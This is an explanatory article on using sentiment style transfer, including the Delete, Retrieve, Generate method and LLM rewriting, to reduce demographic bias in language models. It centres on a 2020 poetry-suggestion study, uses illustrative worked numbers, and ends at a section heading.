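# Sentiment style transfer as data augmentation against demographic bias in text generation

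## How text models link groups with negative content, and two ways to edit the data

Sentiment transfer automatically rewrites a text to make its language positive instead of negative, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of the content as close to the original as possible. It is one kind of style transfer, which changes a single attribute of a text and keeps everything else. Models that produce text learn from their training data to follow mentions of some groups with negative content. One proposed remedy is to take the negative examples that mention a group, rewrite them as positive ones that keep the mention, and train on the result. Sheng and Uthus (2020), in *Investigating Societal Biases in a Poetry Composition System*, ran the only direct test of this idea, on software that suggests the next verse to someone writing a poem.

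Such training can succeed in two ways, and a method can achieve either without the other. It can raise the sentiment level, which is the average sentiment, across all groups, of text that follows a demographic mention (a word or phrase that names a group, such as "the woman" or "the Muslim"). Or it can close the sentiment gap, which is the difference in sentiment between the text a model produces for one group and for another.

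### How the association gets into the model

A language model takes the beginning of a sentence and computes, for every word it knows, how likely that word is to come next. Developers train it by lowering a quantity called cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really did come next, averaged over the training text. Suppose 1,000 training sentences begin by naming group A, and 300 of them go on to something negative. Write *p* for the probability that the model gives to a negative continuation. The average loss on that choice is

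−(0.3 ln *p* + 0.7 ln(1 − *p*))

and it is smallest at *p* = 0.3, where it comes to about 0.61. If only 10% of the sentences about some other group B are negative, a model that treated A as it treats B would set *p* = 0.1 for A and incur a loss of about 0.76. Training moves the model away from that even-handed setting and towards the frequency in the data. Nothing in the objective separates a prejudice from a rule of grammar, since both are regularities that help to predict the next word. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, saw the effect during training itself: the gender bias of their models grew as the loss fell.

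How often the negative continuation appears in the output depends on how the developer chooses words from these probabilities. Choosing at random in proportion to them gives negative sentences about group A 30% of the time. Always choosing the more likely option would give no negative sentences about group A, but only negative sentences about a group for which the negative continuation has a 51% probability.

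Large training corpora associate some demographic groups with more negative language than others. *The Pile* (2021) measured the average sentiment of words near phrases such as "black man" or "white woman" in its 800-gigabyte collection of English text, and found it lowest for phrases with "black", at −0.15. (Every racial group had a negative average, perhaps because news reports so often use these phrases to describe suspects.) *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a corpus scraped from the web, and found that 73.2% of the sentiment-carrying words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on C4 showed the same bias across thousands of questions about whether the Arab or the Jewish person in a short scene was, for example, the bad driver. The gap in positive words shrank to 4.5 percentage points in *New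 York Times* articles and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera.

A match between one corpus and one model proves little, and the C4 researchers wrote that they had not shown a causal link. In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) compared 30 nationalities and ethnicities using BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. They scored the sentiment of the sentences containing each name in BERT's training data, and measured how far the name alone shifts the sentiment BERT assigns to a neutral sentence. The two correlate at 0.59, which leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. For instance, "Turk" and "Vietnamese" occur in equally positive sentences, but "Turk" shifts the assigned sentiment strongly towards negative and "Vietnamese" hardly does.

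The best evidence from a text-generating model concerns occupations rather than sentiment. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined OLMo 7B, a model whose entire training corpus is public. In a sample of that corpus, only 28 of 220 occupations occur more often with female words than with male ones. The model's output closely tracks these proportions but exaggerates them. On a scale where 0 means an even split between men and women, the average imbalance rises from 0.25 in the corpus to 0.35 in the output. Changing the prompts or the sampling method made almost no difference, but further training on a much smaller set of instructions and answers reduced the imbalance to 0.21. A version with an additional round of training on preferred answers overshot, with women over-represented in most occupations. These results are encouraging for efforts to repair associations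 by editing data, though they suggest that the model may overcorrect.

Later and larger models still have this problem. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher, found notably lower average sentiment for some groups and no clear trend with model size. In *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other traits the model added. Every model produced between 20 and 45 associations that a panel of 247 people in Britain judged harmful. Some of these models score almost perfectly on older tests, which measure whether a model recognises stereotypes rather than whether it avoids writing them.

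### Why it counts as a harm

The literature distinguishes two kinds of harm. A system does representational harm when it portrays some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. It does allocational harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups.

Negative text about a group is a representational harm, but researchers have often justified studying it on the grounds that it might one day lead to allocational harm, for example if stereotypes influence who gets an interview. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that 21% named allocational harm among their motives, while only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They argue that representational harm matters in its own right, because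 language is one of the means by which a society keeps some groups below others. A single product can also cause both harms. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, give the example of an educational chatbot that responds more negatively to topics about one ethnicity. Students of that ethnicity will tend to stop using it and so miss what it could have taught them.

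### Sentiment and regard

Negative sentences about groups have to be found before they can be edited, usually with a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. The classifier labels the language of the sentence as a whole. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed a second measure, regard, for how positively or negatively a text portrays the group it mentions. In the paper's example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone," where XYZ stands for a person, the sentiment is negative because the sentence describes a lonely death, but the regard for XYZ is positive.

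Sentiment and regard match more closely on some topics than on others. Sheng and her co-authors had people label 302 usable sentences written by language models. The labels for sentiment and regard correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how others thought of a person, and at 0.70 in sentences about the person's work. Sentences about jobs tend to have neutral wording even when readers look down on the job. For example, two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

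An automatic classifier adds its own errors. The study's main classifier gave scores that correlated with human judgements of regard at only 0.61 overall, and at 0.54 for sentences about work. Researchers still use both sentiment and regard, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports them side by side, but the rewriting methods in this field work on sentiment.

### Two edits to the same sentence

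Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training examples in which one chosen feature is changed and the rest stays the same. In the sentence "The woman was known for her cruelty," one could change either the gender or the sentiment.

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Group swap | The man was known for his cruelty. |
| Sentiment flip | The woman was known for her kindness. |

Lu and colleagues introduced the group swap, the earlier of the two edits, in 2018 and named it counterfactual data augmentation. They applied it to gender, using a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". They designed it to break the link between a group and the rest of the sentence. Once the corpus contains both versions of each sentence, cruel content is associated equally with women and men. However, the swap also doubles the amount of cruel content, because it keeps each original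 sentence and adds a copy.

Flipping sentiment targets another link, between mentioning a group and saying something negative. When the data includes both the original and flipped sentences, "The woman was known for her" leads to kindness as often as to cruelty. The edit does not compare groups, so whether women are then described as favorably as men depends on what happens to the sentences about men.

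Either edit can add the new sentence to the corpus or replace the old one with it. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, preferred replacement because adding a swapped copy of everything produces odd statistics, with almost every word occurring an even number of times. They swapped each document with a probability of one half, which mixes the groups without doubling the text. For the group swap, the choice mostly affects the corpus's size and word statistics, but for the sentiment flip it also changes how much negative text remains.

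### A worked corpus

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 sentences about group A, 300 of them negative, and 1,000 about group B, 100 of them negative. The rest are positive. The table shows the share of negative sentences after each of four edits, assuming every rewrite works. The average column represents the sentiment level (a lower share of negative sentences means a higher level), and the gap is in percentage points.

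| Edit | A | B | Average | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20 | 3 : 1 |
| Replace half the negatives with positives | 15% | 5% | 10% | 10 | 3 : 1 |
| Keep everything, add a positive twin for each negative | 23.1% | 9.1% | 16.1% | 14 | 2.5 : 1 |
| Keep everything, add a flipped twin for every sentence | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 : 1 |
| Keep everything, add a group-swapped twin for every sentence | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1 : 1 |

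Replacing half the negatives is the sentiment flip in its simplest form. Negative text about both groups falls by half, and so does the gap. Yet a sentence about A is still three times as likely to be negative as a sentence about B, just as it was before anyone touched the data. Someone who measures bias as a difference will report that it halved, and someone who divides one negative share by the other will report no change. Dividing the positive shares instead gives a third answer, since 70 to 90 becomes 85 to 95, which is closer to equal. All three are correct descriptions of the same corpus. (Researchers at DeepMind built more formal measures of the gap, which compare whole distributions of sentiment scores.)

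Adding a positive twin of each negative sentence is less effective than it looks, because the original negative sentences stay in the data. Group A ends with 300 negative sentences out of 1,300. The ratio falls a little, but only because A had more negative sentences and so received more twins.

Flipping in both directions removes the gap completely, because each group now has as many negative sentences as positive ones and the group's name no longer predicts sentiment. But no one would want the result, since the share of negative text rises from 20% to 50%. The group swap also removes the gap, but its drawback is easier to overlook. It leaves the average unchanged and doubles B's share of negative sentences. The swap therefore addresses the complaint that the model treats A worse than B, but not the complaint that it writes too many unpleasant things about people, and members of group B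 have some reason to object.

Sheng and Uthus chose to make the suggestions less negative for all groups without requiring equal sentiment across groups. They reasoned that verses with equal sentiment may still carry different stereotypes about different groups.

The result for replacement holds more generally. Suppose an editor rewrites a share *q* of the negative sentences about each group, and a share *s* of the rewrites really do come out positive. Of a group's original negative share, the part *qs* disappears and the part 1 − *qs* remains. As this factor is the same for both groups, it multiplies the difference between them too:

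new gap = old gap × (1 − *qs*)

If half the negative sentences are rewritten (*q* = 0.5) and 60% of the rewrites succeed (*s* = 0.6), each group's negative share is multiplied by 1 − *qs* = 0.7. Group A's share falls from 30% to 21% and group B's from 10% to 7%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The ratio stays at 3 to 1 for any value of *qs* below 1. At *qs* = 1 the gap closes, but only because no negative sentences remain about either group.

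These calculations assume that *q* and *s* are the same for both groups, but in practice they may well differ. If *q* stays at 0.5 but 80% of the rewrites succeed for B and only 20% for A, perhaps because the negative sentences about A are harder to rewrite, A falls to 27% and B to 6%. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them widens to 21 points. In this corpus, the gap widens whenever the success rate for B is more than three times the rate for A.

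An editor could instead narrow the gap by rewriting only the sentences about A. With a success rate of 60%, rewriting all 300 negative sentences would still leave 120 of them negative, so A would be at 12% compared with B's 10%. The quality of the rewriting therefore limits how far this method can narrow the gap.

### What the sentiment flip takes for granted

The arithmetic concerns a corpus with correct labels and clean rewrites. To get from there to a less biased model takes five assumptions.

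1. Sentiment stands in for bias. The correlation with regard makes this reasonable for sentences about reputation and shakier for sentences about work. It fails for stereotypes with no negative words in them. Among the associations that Le Jeune and colleagues recorded, 12 of the 23 models tied Jewish characters to financial professions, and all 23 tied non-binary characters to the arts. A sentiment classifier would find nothing in such stories to flip.

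2. The classifier is fair to all groups. If it scores a neutral sentence as negative because of the group's name, the editor will rewrite harmless sentences about that group, and an evaluation with the same classifier will repeat the mistake. Köksal and colleagues avoided existing sentiment datasets for this reason. They point to a restaurant review that begins "Worst mexican ever", from which a model could learn that the word "Mexican" is itself bad news.

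3. The rewrite keeps the meaning. This is harder for sentiment than for, say, formality, because the negative part of a sentence is often the very thing it asserts. "The woman lost her job after she reported the fraud" can become "The woman won a promotion after she reported the fraud." The mention of the group is intact and the language is positive, but the sentence now reports a different event.

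4. The negative original was not a true statement worth learning. Consider "In 1492 Spain expelled the Jews who refused baptism." A classifier would probably call it negative, and in terms of sentiment it would be right. The sentence is also true, and it puts no blame on the people it names. Flip it and the model reads that Spain welcomed them. The group swap does no better here, since Spain did not expel its Christians.

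When a group has a long history of persecution, part of the negative text about it describes what others did to it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, found that "Black" had the lowest sentiment of the racial terms in five of the seven models tested. It warns that text about slavery is often negative and can lower a group's score even when the text isn't prejudiced. Sentiment dictionaries can worsen this problem. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) describes a neutral sentence about a South African town that was scored as negative because it contained the word "apartheid".

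Human annotators can distinguish factual accounts of harm to a group from biased text. The guidelines in *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations with chatbots, exempt factual and historical explanations unless they present the harm as natural to the group or deserved by it. An editor could apply a similar rule before rewriting anything, but this requires judging what the sentence claims, which a sentiment classifier does not do.

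5. The model generalises from the edited examples. The rule about 1 − *qs* describes the training text, and the output follows only if the model carries the change over to prompts it has not met. Sheng and Uthus had a warning of this in their preliminary runs. When they rewrote only the examples with a demographic mention, about 2% of their data, the suggested verses did not become more positive overall.

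## Rewriting a sentence's sentiment: the Delete, Retrieve, Generate method

Sheng and Uthus rewrote their verses with a method that Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, had developed for online reviews. It relies on the fact that a few words usually carry a sentence's sentiment. In "The chicken was delicious," only "delicious" does, and the rest of the sentence suggests what kind of word could replace it, such as "bland" rather than "rude". The method deletes the words that carry the sentiment, retrieves words of the opposite sentiment from a similar sentence, and generates a new sentence with them.

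The Delete, Retrieve, Generate method needs a set of negative sentences and a set of positive ones. The sentences don't have to be paired across the two sets, which helps because people rarely write both a positive and a negative version of the same review. Sheng and Uthus used their sentiment classifier to label 166,000 verses as negative and 100,000 as positive.

### One verse through the four steps

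Take "like warring giants angry huge and cruel", a verse from the poetry study. The first step gives every phrase of up to four words a score for how strongly it points to negative text:

score = (count in negative text + λ) / (count in positive text + λ)

Li and colleagues set λ, a smoothing term, to 1. Without it, a phrase that appeared even once in negative text but never in positive text would have an infinite score. A phrase that scores above a chosen threshold is an attribute marker, meaning it is much more frequent in texts of one sentiment than the other. Li and colleagues chose their thresholds largely by looking at the markers each one produced, and settled on 15 for Yelp's business reviews and 5.5 for Amazon's product reviews. Sheng and Uthus used 10. The counts below are invented, but they lead to the deletions reported in the poetry study.

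| Word | In negative verses | In positive verses | Score | Above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warring | 21 | 1 | 11.0 | yes |
| angry | 65 | 2 | 22.0 | yes |
| cruel | 130 | 4 | 26.2 | yes |
| giants | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | no |
| huge | 12 | 9 | 1.3 | no |

The second step deletes the markers and leaves "like giants huge and". It deletes "warring" along with the other two markers, although the word describes the giants' actions more than anyone's opinion of them.

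In the third step, the system searches the positive verses for the one whose remaining words, after the same kind of deletion, overlap most with what is left of the original, with rare words counting for more. It then borrows that verse's positive markers. For "by those whose wrongs his soul had moved", for example, it deleted "wrongs" and borrowed "tender memory". It borrowed nothing for the verse about the giants, presumably because the closest positive verse contained no phrase above the threshold.

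In the fourth step, a recurrent neural network, an older kind of model that reads and writes text word by word, combines the remaining words with the borrowed ones. It turned the verse into "like giants huge and sweet". Nothing had been borrowed for this verse, so "sweet" must have come from the network itself. Luck may have played a part, because in the original design the network receives only the borrowed phrases, with no separate label for the target sentiment. A later filter does favour positive results. The original system writes a version for each of the ten most similar sentences and keeps the one that a language model trained on positive text rates as most probable. The verse about wrongs came out less well, as "by those tender memory whose his own soul had moved".

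### Training without matching sentences

The network cannot learn from pairs of negative and positive versions, because there are none. Li and colleagues train it to rebuild sentences from their parts instead. Given the positive review "great food and friendly staff", the system removes "great" and "friendly" and hands the network the content ("food and staff") and the two markers separately. Training then raises the probability of the original sentence. If *x* is the sentence, *c* its content and *a* its markers, training maximises

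Σ log p(*x* | *c*, *a*)

over all sentences in both piles. The right answer is always available, since it is the sentence itself. To flip a negative sentence, the system supplies that sentence's content together with markers from a positive one.

During training, the markers always fit because they come from the sentence the network has to rebuild, so it could do well by merely putting them back in. In use, they come from a different sentence and may need small adjustments. Li and colleagues therefore add noise during training by replacing each marker, with 10% probability, with another of the same sentiment that differs by one word. For example, "was very rude" might become "very rude". The target remains the original sentence, so the network learns to add or drop the small words that make a phrase fit.

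### How good the rewrites were

Paid raters judged rewrites of 400 sentences from each of three datasets: Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews, and image captions that the systems had to make romantic or humorous. They scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on grammar, keeping the content, and matching the target sentiment or style. A rewrite counted as successful if it scored at least 4 on all three.

| Share of successful rewrites | Yelp | Amazon | Captions |
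|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 14% | 11% | 18% |
| Delete, Retrieve, Generate | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Human writers | 75% | 44% | 56% |

This was a clear advance in 2018, and it still meant that seven out of ten rewritten reviews failed. (The test was demanding, as even the human writers failed on more than half of the Amazon reviews.)

An automatic classifier gave much better results, finding the target sentiment in 88.7% of the Yelp rewrites. That figure is the closest measure here of *s*, the share of rewrites that come out positive, which is used to calculate the sentiment gap. But a high *s* is easy to achieve, since a baseline that returned the most similar sentence of the opposite sentiment, without editing it, reached 95.4%. On poetry, the method lost more of the meaning than it kept, according to human ratings collected by Sheng and Uthus.

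Li and colleagues also compared the words the system tagged as markers with the words people change when they flip a sentence's sentiment by hand. On Yelp, people changed 72% of the tagged words. When they kept a tagged word, they had usually changed the words around it, turning "don't like" into "like". In a small sample, though, 16% of the tagged words that people kept had nothing to do with sentiment. One was "walked out", which the system had tagged because of the reviews it tends to appear in.

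### When a group's name becomes a marker

The system can also delete the name of a group, because the score is a ratio of counts and doesn't distinguish an insult from a noun that often appears near insults. Suppose a group's name occurs 90 times in negative text and 10 times in positive text. Its score is (90 + 1)/(10 + 1), or about 8.3, so a system with a threshold of 5 deletes it.

The rewritten sentence may then be positive but no longer about the same group. If the developer adds it to the corpus alongside the original, the association between the group and negative text does not change. If the developer replaces the original with it, the corpus loses a mention of the group along with the negative sentence. After enough replacements, the corpus would contain very little about the group.

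Some more invented counts show which names are at risk.

| Phrase | Negative | Positive | Score | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of group A | 90 | 10 | 8.3 | deleted | kept | kept |
| Name of group B | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | kept | kept | kept |
| Name of a rarely mentioned group | 12 | 0 | 13.0 | deleted | deleted | kept |
| "poor" + name of group B | 20 | 0 | 21.0 | deleted | deleted | deleted |

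The method is most likely to delete the names of groups with the most lopsided coverage, which are the groups the sentiment flip is supposed to help. At a threshold of 5, the flip works for B but fails for A, so only B's text improves and the sentiment gap widens. Rare names are vulnerable because a dozen negative sentences are enough to get them deleted. Since markers can be up to four words long, the method can also delete a name as part of a phrase even if it would keep the name by itself.

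The sizes of the two piles also matter because the formula uses raw counts. With 166,000 negative and 100,000 positive verses, a word that is equally common per verse in both piles scores about 1.7 for negativity. At a threshold of 10, a word therefore counts as a negative marker if it is about six times as common per verse in the negative pile, while a positive marker must be nearly 17 times as common in the positive pile.

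Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, removed mentions of the group intentionally, to turn gender-biased text into neutral text. Their system finds the words that a bias classifier relies on most, blanks them out and fills the blanks with words that the classifier rates as neutral. The blanked words were often the mentions of the group. "Foreign women" became "foreign person", and a comment about an article disparaging women as idiots became one about an article disparaging "them" as idiots, which kept the contempt but removed the reference to women.

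When Tokpo and Calders switched off the component that carries over the sentence's overall meaning, the system rewrote the same comment with "muslims" in place of "women". This version scored higher for neutrality than the full system, 93.4% against 88.1%, presumably because the classifier detected only gender bias. The full system kept more content and wrote more fluently than Delete, Retrieve, Generate on automatic measures. Tokpo and Calders did not use human raters, and they left training a fairer language model on the rewritten text to future work.

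A developer who wants to keep the mention of a group can give the system a list of protected words, so that it may delete "poor" but never the group's name after it. Whoever writes the list must decide what to do with words such as "native", which only sometimes name a group, and with slurs, where the mention and the insult are the same word. The network in the fourth step can still leave out a name that the list protected from deletion, so the developer should also search the output for it.

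The other safeguard is to rewrite only the text that follows the mention, as Sheng and Uthus did. Their training examples are pairs of consecutive verses, with the mention in the first verse, and they rewrote only the second. After "by the path an indian sat", the verse "then i cried and ran away" became "then i sing that human delight". The new verse has little to do with the scene on the path, but that is a fault of the rewriting, not the safeguard. This method leaves the mention unchanged, whatever its score. The drawback is that negative words before the mention stay too, so "The cruel woman left" would not be rewritten at all.

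Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021) also kept the mention and changed what came after it, in a small test at the end of *STYLEPTB*, a paper on fine-grained style changes. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, complete "The man worked as" and "The woman worked as" 50 times each. They counted 49 of the completions as biased because the occupation contained words closely associated with "man" or "woman". They then replaced each of those occupations with one drawn at random from all 100 sentences, so that a woman who had worked as a nurse became a construction worker. Two annotators judged 22 of the 49 sentences significantly less biased and 5 slightly less biased. They saw little or no change in the other 22, perhaps because the draw often returned another stereotyped job. The researchers did not train a model on the edited sentences. They also did not try to change sentiment, though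 another example in the paper comes close to a sentiment flip by removing the crying from a sentence about a woman walking home from the theatre.

### Whether sentiment is a style at all

It is doubtful that a sentence's content survives a change of sentiment, as the term "style transfer" implies, and researchers have argued about this since the method appeared. *What is wrong with style transfer for texts? (2018)* proposes that a style should be independent of meaning, so that one could express any information in any style. Formality passes this test, but sentiment seems to fail it, since calling a woman kind instead of cruel makes a different claim about her. The paper argues that if sentiment depends on meaning, it makes no sense to talk of transferring it as a style, and that otherwise there must be some way to split a text into two independent parts. A successor to the method, *Transforming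 Delete, Retrieve, Generate Approach for Controlled Text Style Transfer (2019)*, simply assumes such a split, into content with no sentiment and markers that hold all of it.

Researchers usually justify treating sentiment as a style by saying that any attribute labelled in a corpus can count as one. The review *Text Style Transfer (2020)* explains this view but concedes that changing sentiment arguably changes meaning. According to *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text (2021)*, sentiment became a standard task because large labelled datasets exist, industry has uses for it, and swapping a few words is often enough to change it.

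Human ratings support the critics. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) compared ratings of how strongly a rewrite changed the text with ratings of how much content it kept. For sentiment the correlation was −0.34, so the more a rewrite changed the sentiment, the less content raters tended to think it had kept. The correlation was positive in four other sets of ratings, which covered formality, simplification and the tone of arguments.

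So "style" is probably the wrong word, but changing the meaning is what makes the edit useful for reducing bias. If sentiment were strictly a style, a rewrite would describe the woman's cruelty more pleasantly, and a model would still learn that she was cruel. The change of meaning is most objectionable where the text reports facts, as with the expulsion of the Jews from Spain, and matters little in a poem about giants.

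### Rewriting with a prompted language model

Today a developer would more likely use a large language model for the rewriting, which requires no table of markers and no network to train. The model works from the whole sentence, so it can rephrase "don't like" or change a verb when an adjective requires it. The developer can use the prompt to specify that the name of the group must stay, and can apply the same prompt to any text, even all the toxic text in a pre-training corpus.

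Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, tested this on Yelp reviews with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the model a one-line instruction naming the target sentiment, then used a classifier to estimate the star rating of each rewrite. Rewrites meant to be very positive averaged 4.60 stars out of 5, and those meant to be very negative averaged 1.52. In a typical rewrite, slightly under half of the words also appeared in the original in the same order.

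The team then used GPT-4o-mini to produce training data for a smaller model. They used a longer prompt, instructing the model to keep the aspects under review, such as food and service, but adjust how the review described them, so the review's claims were expected to change. The classifier checked each rewrite, and the model got up to ten attempts before the researchers discarded the example. The smaller model, trained on the rewrites that passed, averaged 4.94 stars for very positive and about 1.2 for very negative. Because a classifier both selected the training data and scored the results, some of that gain may reflect learning what classifiers score well. The check-and-retry loop would still suit a sentiment flip well.

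Producing an exact degree of sentiment is harder than flipping it. Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *SENSESHIFT*, set targets on a scale from −1 to 1 and found that a trained model with at most 395 million parameters matched them better than prompted models many times its size. The trained model masks a whole sentence and writes a new one from the surrounding text. For a sentiment flip, this would be the worst case of the deletion problem, because it removes any mention in the sentence along with everything else. A flip also needs little such precision, since it only has to turn negative into positive, which GPT-4o-mini already does in most cases.

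The method is worse at keeping a sentence's meaning than at changing its sentiment, and meaning preservation is also harder to measure. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of rewrites, most of them by language models from 2023. GPT-4's ratings of how well English rewrites had changed the sentiment had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for a trained classifier. For content preservation, the correlation was 0.42 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for BLEU, a widely used count of shared word sequences, and no single measure exceeded 0.54.

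Pauli and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to similarity scores dropping both when a rewrite changes the sentiment as requested and when it gets a fact wrong, so readers can't tell from the score which happened. They built 500 test rewrites to expose this problem. For a headline about the president of China having lunch with the president of Brazil, one rewrite has the two leaders strengthening important ties over lunch. Another stays closer to the original wording but replaces the Brazilian president with the first lady. On the full test set, many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgement.

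Such a measure would just as easily miss a rewrite that praises the wrong group, because that rewrite differs from a correct one by a single word. The developer can catch most of these errors without measuring meaning, by searching each rewrite for the original group's name. The search will miss rewrites that keep the name but praise someone else.

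## The 2020 poetry study: training on rewritten verses

Sheng and Uthus set out to improve a poetry system that suggests verses written in advance. A text model has produced a large stock of them in the styles of classic American poets such as Walt Whitman and Emily Dickinson. When a user types a line, a second model searches the stock for verses that could follow it and lists the best matches first. The user can take one, change it or ignore them all.

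Sheng and Uthus retrained only the second model. Their experiment therefore tests the sentiment flip on retrieval, which means finding and ranking existing text, and provides little direct evidence about models that compose word by word. The possible improvement is also limited, because retraining can't make the system suggest a verse that isn't in the stock.

They chose the ranking model partly because few researchers had looked for bias in retrieval, and partly because ranking can amplify bias already in the stock of verses. In their opening example, the system offered "Hide in the shame of their loveless men" and two other negative verses after "The women". After "The men", it offered "Lay on their crowns at their gracious whim". Some of the neutral verses were also stereotyped, with wings and dolls for the women and rifles for the men, and flipping sentiment does not remove those stereotypes.

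### How the ranking model learns

The ranking model is a dual encoder, a pair of neural networks that turn two texts into lists of numbers and compare them. It follows the design in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), built for the Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails. One network encodes the input verse *x* and the other encodes a candidate next verse *y*. The score S(*x*, *y*) is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. Because a candidate's numbers don't depend on the input, the system can compute them for all candidates in advance. It then needs only to encode the user's new line and run a fast search.

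For training data, Sheng and Uthus took poems from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books that are out of copyright, and paired each verse with the one after it. The model trains on 100 pairs at a time. For each input verse, the right answer is the verse that followed it in the poem, and the next verses of the other 99 pairs serve as wrong answers. The model gives the right answer the probability

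P(*y* | *x*) = exp S(*x*, *y*) / Σ exp S(*x*, *y*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all the candidates, right and wrong. The loss is −log P, averaged over the 100 pairs, and it falls when the right answer's score rises relative to the others. The researchers also counted the input verse itself as a wrong answer, which improved retrieval in early runs.

### Making the negative verse a wrong answer

The baseline model trains on the original version of the earlier pair that begins "by the path an indian sat". For the augmented model, the rewritten second verse becomes the right answer, and the original second verse is added to the wrong answers.

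The scores below are invented, and the list is much shorter than a real batch.

| Candidate | Score | Baseline | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| then i cried and ran away | 2 | right, 67% | wrong, 58% |
| then i sing that human delight | 0.5 | absent | right, 13% |
| by the path an indian sat | 1 | wrong, 24% | wrong, 21% |
| it flows so long as falls the rain | 0 | wrong, 9% | wrong, 8% |

With these scores, the baseline loss is 0.41 and the augmented loss is 2.05, so the augmented model's scores need a large correction. Each training step lowers the wrong answers' scores in proportion to their probabilities. Here, about two thirds of the total reduction goes to the verse about crying.

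This is a stronger edit than replacing the negative verse or adding a positive twin. Replacement only takes the negative verse away, whereas this method trains the model to rank it below the rewrite. (Preference training, a later way of adjusting language models, relies on a similar contrast between a better and a worse completion.)

Most of the effect probably comes from the direct comparison between a verse and its own rewrite, which rewards positive verses in general. Every next verse in a batch is right for one input and wrong for the other 99. If rewriting doubles the number of positive verses among the right answers, it also doubles their number among the wrong answers, so a general preference for positive verses doesn't lower the loss on the batch. Henderson and colleagues found the same effect with email replies. Common replies often appeared as wrong answers, so their model favoured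 long, specific replies over short, generic ones until they added a correction for how common a reply is.

In each of these comparisons, the rewriting network wrote the right answer and a poet wrote the wrong one, so the model could also reduce its loss by favouring the network's habits, including its broken grammar. Sheng and Uthus did not train a version that would separate these effects, such as one that used the rewrites as right answers but left out the originals.

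### The verses and their sentiment

The dataset contains about 327,000 pairs. Sheng and Uthus divided them by whether the input verse mentions a demographic group, and used a classifier to label the sentiment of each next verse.

| Input verse | Negative next verse | Neutral | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a mention | 2,000 (25%) | 5,000 (63%) | 1,000 (13%) | 8,000 |
| Without a mention | 41,000 (13%) | 253,000 (79%) | 25,000 (8%) | 319,000 |

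They point to the difference between 25% and 13% as an opportunity for bias. But the positive share is also higher after a mention. In total, 38% of the verses that follow mentions are positive or negative, against 21% of the rest. If a negative verse counts as −1 and a positive one as +1, the average is about −0.12 after a mention and −0.05 otherwise. Verses after mentions are therefore more negative on average, but the imbalance is milder than the negative shares alone suggest. Some of it may have nothing to do with attitudes to any group, because a verse that mentions a girl or a soldier's widow is about a person, while many of the others are presumably about weather, flowers or the sea.

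The table also pools all the groups, so it cannot show whether the verses after "woman" are more negative than those after "man". A corpus with a large sentiment gap could produce the same totals as one with none.

These labels come from a classifier that the researchers built themselves, since they knew of no public poetry dataset with sentiment labels. Two people marked each of 1,550 randomly chosen verses as negative, positive, no impact, mixed or nonsensical. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Sheng and Uthus kept the 1,052 verses where both annotators agreed on negative, positive or no impact, and trained a version of BERT on 843 of them.

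The classifier correctly labelled 88 of the 104 test verses (84.6%). Labelling every verse neutral would have scored 66%. Because the test was so small, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 76% to 90%. That range applies to verses by human poets that were clear enough for two readers to agree on. In the experiment, the classifier also had to judge machine-written suggestions such as "Fate is life of her best she salt born", which it labelled positive.

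Other researchers can still use the labelled verses. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Gutenberg Poem Dataset* lists 892 training verses, 49 more than the study used. It also lists a fourth label, for mixed sentiment, which probably explains the extra verses. The labels in this copy are worth checking before use, because the card's sample entry gives "no impact" for a verse about pale blue berries and peaceful shades that Sheng and Uthus print as their example of a positive one. *MMTEB* (2025), a large benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, includes a poem sentiment task with 209 verses, as many as the study's development and test sets combined.

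### Which verses they rewrote

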